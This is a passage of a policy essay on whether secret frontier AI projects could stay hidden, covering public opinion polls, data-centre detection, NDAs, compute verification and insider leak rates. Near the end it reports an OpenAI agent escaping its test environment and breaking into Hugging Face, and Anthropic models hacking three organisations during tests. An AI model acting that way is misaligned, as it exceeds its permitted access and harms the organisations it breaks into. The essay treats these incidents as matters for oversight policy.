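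Surveys outside the United States have the same gap, and they show how much attitudes differ between countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries surveyed that spring. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in South Korea. Support for regulation is more widespread. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. In a British survey from late 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Governments in many countries might therefore find public support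 for stopping secret projects at home, but a developer could look for a country where people worry less.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute tested the effect of wording by offering the same policy against different alternatives. One option was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was mandatory standards to prevent extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

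| Policy | Alternative offered | Support for the policy | Support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on AI fell from 63 per cent to 21 per cent when people could choose standards instead. An activist could truthfully cite the first figure and an AI company the second. Support for some oversight varied much less. The AI Policy Institute described federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

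Nobody seems to have tested how support for disclosure changes with what people are told about it. A pollster could ask whether a company should have to announce a powerful internal model, then tell half the respondents that the announcement might help China and the other half that the model was rewriting the company's own safety software. The difference between the two halves' answers would be more informative than another poll showing 89 per cent support.

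### Competition with China

China is the most likely reason for people to tolerate a secret AI project, particularly a government one. But when pollsters make people choose between safety and staying ahead, large majorities usually choose safety. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent for the United States to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

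Many Americans want AI to be developed cautiously but also want the United States to stay ahead of China. In the late September Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 81 per cent put safety before innovation, yet 69 per cent said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). CBS News likewise found that most Americans wanted AI to slow down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. An official could therefore defend a secret project by saying that it was careful and that it was needed to stay ahead of China.

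The University of Maryland asked respondents to judge arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, including the warning that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who use the weapons anyway. Afterwards, 74 per cent still wanted the United States to work towards a treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024. So a large majority can still support a proposal after hearing that it could help enemies, at least when it would bind those enemies too. That condition isn't met by disclosing a secret project, which would bind only the country that disclosed it.

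People also distinguish between military uses. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 51 per cent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36 per cent supported it. Opinion on using AI for military surveillance for security purposes was almost evenly split, with 45 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against. If a leak revealed a secret surveillance system, about half the country would initially support it.

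### Would anyone vote on it?

Politicians can safely ignore what a majority wants on an issue if those people vote based on other issues. In March 2026, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* by Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 30th in importance among 40 issues facing the country. It used a method called maxdiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists, so they cannot call everything important. AI was rising faster than any other issue in the study, but from a low starting point.

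Public concern about AI looks greater when poll questions don't ask people to weigh it against other issues. Asked one such question on 15–18 May, 77 per cent of 1,002 registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). By late September, 71 per cent of registered voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them would have abandoned their party over the issue.

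Before the midterms on 3 November, AI became an important issue in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republicans distanced themselves from President Trump's support for data centres, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. But opposition to data centres is mostly about local effects, at least in polls. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Asked about three possible reasons, 72 per cent of these opponents chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Not knowing what the data centre would be used for was not one of the reasons offered, so we can't tell how many opponents cared about that.

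Voters who do care may not know whom to support. In October, 49 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 19 per cent the Republicans, The Pulse of NH reported. About four in ten trusted neither in the AP-NORC poll. The Democrats' lead looked clearer in the Quinnipiac University Poll, at 42 to 29 per cent among registered voters. Only 13 per cent said there was no difference between the parties, but they had to volunteer that answer, which is harder than choosing "neither" when a pollster offers it.

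This distrust extends to government. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed on 13–15 May thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate uses of AI. In Hibbard's argument, the public turns to the government to find and stop secret projects. Many Americans would like the government to do this but don't expect it to succeed, and a developer might also expect it to fail.

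### Do people punish secrecy or failure?

Political scientists have studied this question in foreign policy, where governments have long hidden operations. For *Why So Secretive?* (*Journal of Politics*, 2020), Rachel Myrick ran survey experiments on Americans. She gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, varying whether the government had acted secretly and whether its operation had succeeded, so that differences in the groups' answers could be traced to those details. Success affected people's approval much more than secrecy did, even though Americans say they dislike government secrecy in the abstract.

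Secrecy can even make a decision look better. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, a 2014 paper in *Political Psychology*, Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found that participants gave more weight to foreign policy information when they believed it had been secret, and thought more highly of decisions based on it.

If people reacted to AI in the same way, Hibbard's deterrent would be much weaker than the polls suggest. The public would probably be furious at a company that secretly built a dangerous model and lost control of it, but it would also be furious if the company had built the model openly. It might forgive a company that used a secretly built model to cure a disease, especially if the company explained that secrecy had kept the model away from China. Ambitious developers often feel sure they will succeed, so the threat of exposure would do little to deter them.

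The public may tolerate secrecy less from a company than from a government. Most people accept that a government has to hide some military operations, since a raid that everyone knows about beforehand will probably fail. A company that hides an AI model may just want to make more money. Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74 per cent told the Quinnipiac University Poll in September that they had little or no trust. But Volkswagen's customers, whom Hibbard took as his example, were angry because the company had lied to them about something they had bought, and someone who never used a secret AI model has no such grievance. An experiment could settle much of this by telling people about a company that either announced or hid an AI model, which then did either good or harm.

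### Whether policy follows opinion

Even if the public wanted secret AI projects stopped, governments would still have to act. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined survey questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words between 1935 and 1979, and found 357 significant changes in American opinion, typically of at least six percentage points. They then checked whether policy had moved in the same direction by a year after the later survey.

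Policy moved with opinion in 43 per cent of cases, against it in 22 per cent and not at all in 33 per cent, and the rest were unclear. When policy changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. The two matched more often when opinion had changed more, about nine times in ten for shifts of 20 points or more, and on issues that people cared about. Policy might sometimes have changed opinion instead, but Page and Shapiro found that opinion more often moved first.

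These results are less encouraging for Hibbard's side than they seem, because they concern changes in opinion. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who thought businesses weren't transparent enough about AI hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who wanted more regulation rose from 69 to 74 per cent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The largest change was therefore in hostility to AI itself, while demand for transparency was already high and had not yet led to much of a response.

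Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy, they recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support for each proposal among people at the median income and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it.

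Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens hardly mattered once they accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups, although they seemed to matter when considered alone. The estimated effect of moving from the least to the most support was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, where 1 would mean going from certain failure to certain success. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposals that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. Proposals also often failed just because change is difficult. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time.

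The main criticism is that rich and middle-income Americans usually agree, which makes it hard to say whose opinion had the effect. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method would tend to underestimate the influence of average citizens even if they had a lot. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent, too small a gap to suggest oligarchy. Gilens and Page can reply that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence of their own. The criticism also applies less to their finding about interest groups, because those groups' positions were not closely related to the public's.

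For AI, the disagreement about the rich may not matter much. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 52 per cent of people in households with more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, twice the share among those with less than $50,000. But 74 per cent of the richer group and 76 per cent of the poorer one said businesses were not transparent enough about AI, and the two groups were one point apart on whether government was regulating it enough. On these questions, the public's most likely opponents are the companies themselves and their lobbyists.

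Such opponents tend to win more easily when an issue is less salient. Legislators know that voters may punish them over an issue in the news. On a technical issue that few people follow, they hear mostly from the companies concerned, which also know the most about it. Pepper Culpepper called this "quiet politics" in a 2011 book about the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted so long as the public paid little attention. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states. State law matched majority opinion only about half the time overall, though more often on salient issues.

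Even these studies may give too optimistic a picture of disclosure, because they could only include policies that pollsters had asked about, and pollsters have barely begun to ask about the disclosure of internal AI models.

In June 2026, an AI Policy Institute poll found that likely voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. On 29 September, Trump instead announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves. The agreement gave the public part of what it wanted, including outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, but companies remained free to drop these measures. Voters see their electricity bills every month, but most would not easily notice if a company stopped assessing a model they had never heard of.

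## Buildings, power and chips as signs of a large project

Hibbard's prediction that a secret AI project's use of resources would reveal it has held up well, at least for large buildings. Epoch AI publishes a list of 96 AI data centres whose computers could together draw 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch's researchers have no special access to most of these sites and work mainly from permits, company statements and satellite images.

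### Permits, power contracts and images

A developer usually has to tell a local authority what it wants to build. In the United States, it normally needs an air-quality permit as well as a building permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. An application may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of generators, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Many but not all local governments put these documents online, sometimes before construction starts.

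The electricity company often knows sooner, because it may have to build new power lines or even power stations. Some of its paperwork then becomes public. In 2025, an unnamed company wanted thousands of acres in Mason County, Kentucky, and local officials would say little about it. But the regional power cooperative's records from July showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, as Kainz reported for NBC News in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025).

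Anyone can use satellite images to look for construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings soon after work begins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the cost of a recent, more detailed commercial image at between hundreds and several thousand dollars. According to the same study, it can be difficult to find a data centre this way without already knowing roughly where to look.

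Images are more useful for checking what a company has said about a known site. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI company xAI had permission for 15. After local complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

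Images also help outsiders estimate a site's power. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling units and calculates

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is what the computing equipment itself can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which implies about 212. Most estimates are less exact, but Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

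Thermal cameras can show when a data centre starts operating. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones for this, and HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres.

### Chips and money

Chip purchases are harder to connect to a place. The seller and buyer know about an order long before anyone else. The public mostly gets totals, such as Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres, and Nvidia's accounts do not name its largest customers. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each big company owns, and assumes that the chips are in use about three months after they are sold.

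Comparing those sales with known buildings shows roughly how much AI computing capacity outsiders have not located. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites on its list held 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier it had put its coverage at 15 per cent, 404 Media reported. The list's coverage is therefore improving quickly, but perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity is still missing from it.

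Total spending on this scale is also hard to miss. Publicly traded companies must publish their capital spending, and the biggest technology companies will together spend more than $750 billion in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. These quarterly totals rarely show what a particular site cost. Some companies also pay for data centres through separate legal entities, whose debts do not appear on the parent company's balance sheet. The AI Now Institute's *Public Disclosure Laws* proposes banning public companies from using these entities to hide such investments. But lenders want information too, and Epoch AI learned the planned size of a Meta site in Louisiana partly from a credit-rating agency's research.

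### Meta's Hyperion site

That site, called Hyperion, is in Richland Parish, a farming area in the north-east of the state. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that by early 2028 the site will have 1,632 megawatts of IT power and as much computing capacity as 4.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks, which puts the cost of Hyperion at about $62 billion.

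Louisiana officials knew about Meta's plans months before the public did. Governor Jeff Landry signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, on 23 April 2024, according to WWNO's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026). In June he signed a law exempting data centres from sales tax for 20 years. The state did not disclose that it was courting Meta, which had made clear from the start that it would not come without such a tax break, according to NBC Los Angeles' *To land Meta's massive $10 billion data center*. Most people in Louisiana first heard about the project when Landry announced it that December, according to Salon's *Zuckerberg says AI is “for everyone.” So why the secrecy?*.

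The site became much larger than the announcement indicated. Fortune (2026) reported much of the later expansion, and The Independent's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* covered the first power stations.

| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Meta would build a $10 billion data centre on 2,250 acres |
| August 2025 | Regulators had approved three gas power plants, with 2,262 megawatts of capacity |
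| February 2026 | Meta had quietly bought another 1,400 acres |
| March 2026 | The utility would build seven more gas plants, for a total of 7,500 megawatts |
| July 2026 | The project would cost about $50 billion |

Builders started clearing the land on 20 December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first phase to open at the start of 2028. The public learned about Hyperion more than seven months after the governor signed the NDA, but about three years before any of its chips are due to start running. Three years is plenty of time for a government to investigate a data centre, but the announcement came six months too late for residents who might have opposed the tax exemption.

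### How secrecy agreements delay public knowledge

A developer typically compares several places and asks officials in each to sign an NDA before telling them much. It may also negotiate through a subsidiary or contractor with an unfamiliar name. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states and found that in most cases officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies. Five elected officials said the agreements stopped them from sharing information with their constituents. Matt Heinz, an Arizona official, said he did not know an NDA covered him until a spokesperson for the developer accused him of breaking it.

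Under Landry's agreement with Laidley, even the agreement's existence was confidential. Neither side could make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written approval. Either side could make disclosures required by law, but only if it tried to limit them and sought a court order to block them. Journalists still got a copy through a public records request, and WWNO published its terms 27 months after Landry signed it.

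Developers say they want secrecy because competitors could learn their plans and landowners might raise their prices if they knew a rich company needed their land. Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, told NPR that his company uses NDAs mainly to keep officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. He admitted that "it just feels sneaky to people", according to WYSO's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026).

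These are reasonable grounds for hiding a buyer's name until the land purchase goes through, but much weaker grounds for hiding a tax break or a site's water use from the people affected. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data centre without NDAs and put the signed contract on its website. Secrecy can also backfire on the developer, as it did in Saint Charles, Missouri, where the developer withdrew after an angry campaign by residents.

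### Open-records laws and new bills

Open-records laws have helped residents find out about planned data centres much more in some states than in others. In Farmington, Minnesota, five city leaders signed an NDA more than six months before residents learned about a planned data centre. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025) describes how a newspaper then obtained the agreement under the state's records law. Don Gemberling, of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information, argued that officials cannot make public information secret by signing a contract. Kentucky's law, however, has an exemption for companies that have not yet announced their interest in a location, so officials in Mason County could refuse requests from both a resident and NBC News.

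By August 2026, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to ban these NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). That month, Pennsylvania's governor banned the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs about data centres. The New Jersey Senate passed a ban in October (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*).

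Companies have moved faster than most legislatures. Microsoft promised in March to stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October, a day after Jamie Raskin, a senior Democrat in Congress, asked it and three other companies for copies of their agreements. But Amazon will not revisit the NDAs it has already signed, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026). OpenAI made a similar promise in November. Partners and contractors may still ask for secrecy, and one OpenAI project in Wisconsin depends on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency, according to Saxena's *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026).

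### Why a visible building can hold a secret project

If all these promises and bills succeed, people will learn sooner who is building a data centre and how much power and water it will need, but not what its computers are doing. They may not even learn who is using the computers, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

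Detailed electricity readings might also let a utility distinguish a training run from a chatbot service. The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while a chatbot service's demand is steadier. But much of the work that matters most for secrecy is done by running a finished model, as when OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. From outside, agents designing a new AI system look the same as agents answering customers' emails.

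A secret project could also be small compared with the site around it. GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 100,000 chips. If each were as powerful as Nvidia's B200, which is worth roughly two and a half H100s, together they would make up only 6 per cent of Hyperion's projected capacity. Outsiders could try to subtract the computing power that customers use from a company's total and ask what the rest is for. But they would need to know how much computing each customer's request takes, which companies don't usually publish.

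Physical evidence makes it very likely that outsiders will discover a huge new data centre in time to act, but it does little to help them discover what a data centre is secretly used for. If everyone already knows about a company's data centres, only the chance that outsiders will discover a secret use can help deter it.

### Checking how computing power is used

For a short time, companies in the United States had to report some of this to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will reach 8.2 × 10²¹, which is 82 times the threshold. Developers also had to report their largest training runs. But the order provided only restricted disclosure, and it focused on training rather than on what companies did with finished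 models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In September 2026, California enacted AB 1577, a reporting requirement for data centres, as part of a package described in CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. According to the AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, the bill as introduced covered energy, water, waste heat and on-site electricity generation. Reports on these would not show the public what a data centre computes.

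*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggested that companies that rent out computing power could do some of the checking. They already collect technical data for billing and maintenance, and might use it to recognise a large training run without reading the customer's code. This would work best when the developer and the owner of the chips are different companies. Meta owns Hyperion's chips and will use them itself, so it would be reporting on itself.

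Yonadav Shavit proposed a more demanding system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained every model. Inspectors would check that the records on randomly chosen chips matched the logs. They would also track chip sales, so that nobody could stockpile chips outside the system. Shavit and two colleagues tested ways to verify training logs the same year, but on small language models such as GPT-2. No frontier developer is known to have submitted a whole data centre to this kind of inspection.

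The most mature technology is remote attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement about its own state and the software on it. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the H100, mainly so customers can check that their data is protected from the cloud company that owns the machines. Attestation can help a company prove something about its computing, but only if the company wants to.

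Better versions of these systems could show which model ran on which chips and for how long. An inspector would also have to read the instructions staff gave the model to find out that they were using it to design its successor. Those instructions are among the records a company would least want to share.

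## Leaks and whistleblowers

A company's staff know things that satellite images and power bills cannot show, such as which model is running and what it is for. Any employee who knows could tell a journalist or a regulator, or let the secret slip. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and with how long they have to keep quiet.

### How the number of insiders matters

Suppose that each insider has the same chance, p, of revealing the secret in any one year, and that insiders act independently of one another. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is then 1 − p. If N people have to stay silent for t years, the chance of at least one leak is

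1 − (1 − p)^(N·t).

If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of 50 insiders leaks is 39 per cent. If they need to keep the secret for only six months, the chance falls to 22 per cent, the same as for 25 insiders over a full year.

A realistic value of p is hard to find. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. He used three real secrets that insiders had exposed. He counted 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy for PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); 6,700 people and 25 years for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and 500 people and six years for misleading forensic work at the FBI.

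Grimes couldn't observe how likely each secret had been to leak, so he assumed that the chance had reached at least 50 per cent by the time it leaked. For PRISM, this gives a p of about 4 in a million, the lowest of his three estimates. He used it for his main results to be generous to the conspirators. Putting 30,000 people and six years back into the simple formula gives about 51 per cent, but only because he had assumed a chance of at least 50 per cent to begin with. The FBI case gives a p of 245 in a million, 60 times higher.

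| Yearly chance that each insider leaks | 50 insiders, one year | 1,000 insiders, one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (PRISM) | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 (illustration) | 39% | almost 100% |

At the PRISM rate, 50 people could keep a secret for more than 3,000 years before a leak became more likely than not. A developer that believed this figure would have little reason to fear leaks from its staff.

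Grimes's own formula is slightly different and makes less sense than the simple one. He works out the chance of a leak in one year and then treats it as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed one. This hardly matters when p is tiny. But when p is 1 per cent, his formula puts the chance of a leak within a year at only 63 per cent for 1,000 insiders, and adding a million more would not raise it.

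His paper also contained a mistake. The original equations implied that the chance of a secret having leaked could fall as the conspirators died, although a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equations for cases where the number of insiders changes. The estimate of 4 in a million did not change, because it assumes a constant number of insiders.

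### Why the leak rate is so uncertain

Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't. Suppose there had been 100 programmes like PRISM and only one had leaked. Someone who applied Grimes's method to that one alone would put the chance of a leak at 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and overestimate p by a factor of about 70.

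Grimes's headcounts, by contrast, push his estimate of p down. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders, though most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 had known, p would be 100 times higher. For the FBI, he counted all 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 insiders, p would be about 0.4 per cent.

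Grimes admits both problems and thinks his generous estimates of how many people were involved more than offset the effect of choosing exposed cases. He may be right, but he has no evidence about secrets that never came out, so it is hard to see how anyone could check.

The three cases are also an odd basis for predicting other secrets. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so their work was hardly secret from other doctors. Hagen, following the philosopher M Dentith, adds that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. But the formula assumes that everyone who knows a secret is equally likely to reveal it. It also assumes that people don't influence one another, whereas in a real company one resignation may encourage others, or one dismissal may frighten everyone into silence.

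AI companies provide somewhat better evidence, and they leak a lot. Reporters learned that Meta's Avocado had done badly in internal tests, and that Sam Altman had shown Astra to officials before OpenAI announced it. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios for its November 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. If 24 of them were employees and the two companies had 10,000 staff between them (both numbers are illustrative), then at least 0.24 per cent of the staff leaked something that year, about 600 times Grimes's figure. At that rate, a secret would have a 91 per cent chance of leaking within a year if 1,000 people shared it, and an 11 per cent chance if 50 people did.

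But telling a reporter about an argument at work is much less risky than exposing a project that the company is determined to hide. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, and the public still heard about it first from the company, though perhaps nobody thought it worth leaking. A frontier developer would probably struggle to hide something dramatic from the press for long if thousands of its employees knew about it. The evidence is too weak to show whether a few dozen carefully chosen people could keep it secret.

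### A project staffed mostly by AI systems

Fewer people may need to know about a secret AI project as AI automates more of the research. Stix and colleagues warned that a company could accumulate power by automating its own research without anyone outside noticing. A related argument from 2025 is that a small group of people could direct AI systems that did most of the research. This challenges the common assumption that building a superhuman AI would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, so somebody would leak the secret. Unlike human researchers, the AI systems wouldn't have friends outside the company, look for another job or worry about what their children would think of them.

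If p is 0.1 per cent, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of a leak within a year for a project with 1,000 human insiders, and a 5 per cent chance for one with 50. If the AI systems also make the work faster, those people have less time to change their minds.

Research could now plausibly work this way, since about 10,000 agents were running at once when OpenAI's group solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But there are several objections to the idea that a whole project could stay secret this way.

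Kokotajlo allowed for an exception if a company needed to learn from millions of customers to train its best model, since it would then have to release something close to that model. But if future systems don't need to learn from customers, the company could sell an older model and keep the new one for itself.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. Frontier AI costs many billions of dollars to develop, and investors like to see popular products and growing revenue. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025 partly because so many people used ChatGPT. To raise that much for a hidden project, a company would have to tell investors and their advisers about it, which increases N again. But sales of older models might pay for much of the work, and a government that wanted the project could pay for all of it.

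Foreign spies might discover the project anyway, as Kokotajlo expects. This weakens one reason for secrecy but does little to make the project public. A foreign intelligence service that found it would have good reasons to keep quiet, so the people who live near the data centre would still not know about it.

AI systems working on a secret project can also reveal it by accident. In July 2026, during a security test, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI said five days later that its models had done it. The public thus learned about an unreleased model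 because of what the model did, without a human leaker. A large AI workforce with poor safeguards might be worse at keeping secrets than a human one.

AI staff would probably make deliberate leaks less likely, perhaps much less likely. It is less clear whether they would make exposure less likely overall, because that depends on how well the company controls its AIs.

### Getting people to believe it

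A leak deters nobody if people ignore it, and Hagen gives several examples. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress looked into it, but not much happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, but the surveillance still did not become an accepted fact. In Hagen's view, Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had proof. Peter Buxtun also tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972.

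If only half of the insiders who leak can convince anyone, the useful value of p is halved. For 50 insiders and a p of 1 per cent, the chance of effective exposure within a year falls from 39 to 22 per cent. In the earlier deterrence calculation, a developer with roughly that chance of exposure would choose openness only if it expected an enormous penalty.

Hype about AI makes it harder for an insider at an AI company to be believed. If a researcher wrote online that the company's new model was doing the work of its best scientists, many readers would take this for marketing, because AI companies and their admirers have said similar things for years. Pointing to the company's huge data centres would not help much, since everyone already knows that AI companies build them.

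Documents would be more convincing, because outsiders could compare them with each other and with what they already know. A researcher might have internal reports, a long series of messages among managers, or records of the model working on its own. A new proof of a famous theorem would be even easier to check, but like the manuscripts OpenAI published, it would not reveal what else the company uses the model for.

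Evidence of actual harm probably persuades people more easily than evidence of what an AI can do. Hugging Face could show that somebody had broken into its systems, and people didn't need to understand AI to see why that was bad.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how mixed the reaction can be when an insider warns of danger without revealing a secret. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote in public posts that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, took the warning seriously and wrote in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026) that it "sent shockwaves through Washington". President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress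 could not rush AI legislation.

Readers couldn't check Coxon's prediction, so they had to decide how much to trust a young researcher who had worked at one of the companies concerned. Blackburn supported the warning with events the public already knew about, including the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slowdown at the time. Without all this, a lone resignation might have attracted far less attention.

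An insider with good evidence still has to decide how much to disclose and to whom. Publishing a few pages may not persuade anyone, but publishing everything could reveal dangerous technical details or put the insider in prison, and a court may not accept public interest as a defense. It would often be safer to go to a regulator, who could also demand more documents and question the company's managers. That works only if the regulator is competent and isn't helping to keep the secret.

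### What the law protects

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

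A year later, experts whom California's governor had asked for advice on AI policy supported better protection for whistleblowers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that this could reveal information beyond what developers choose to disclose.

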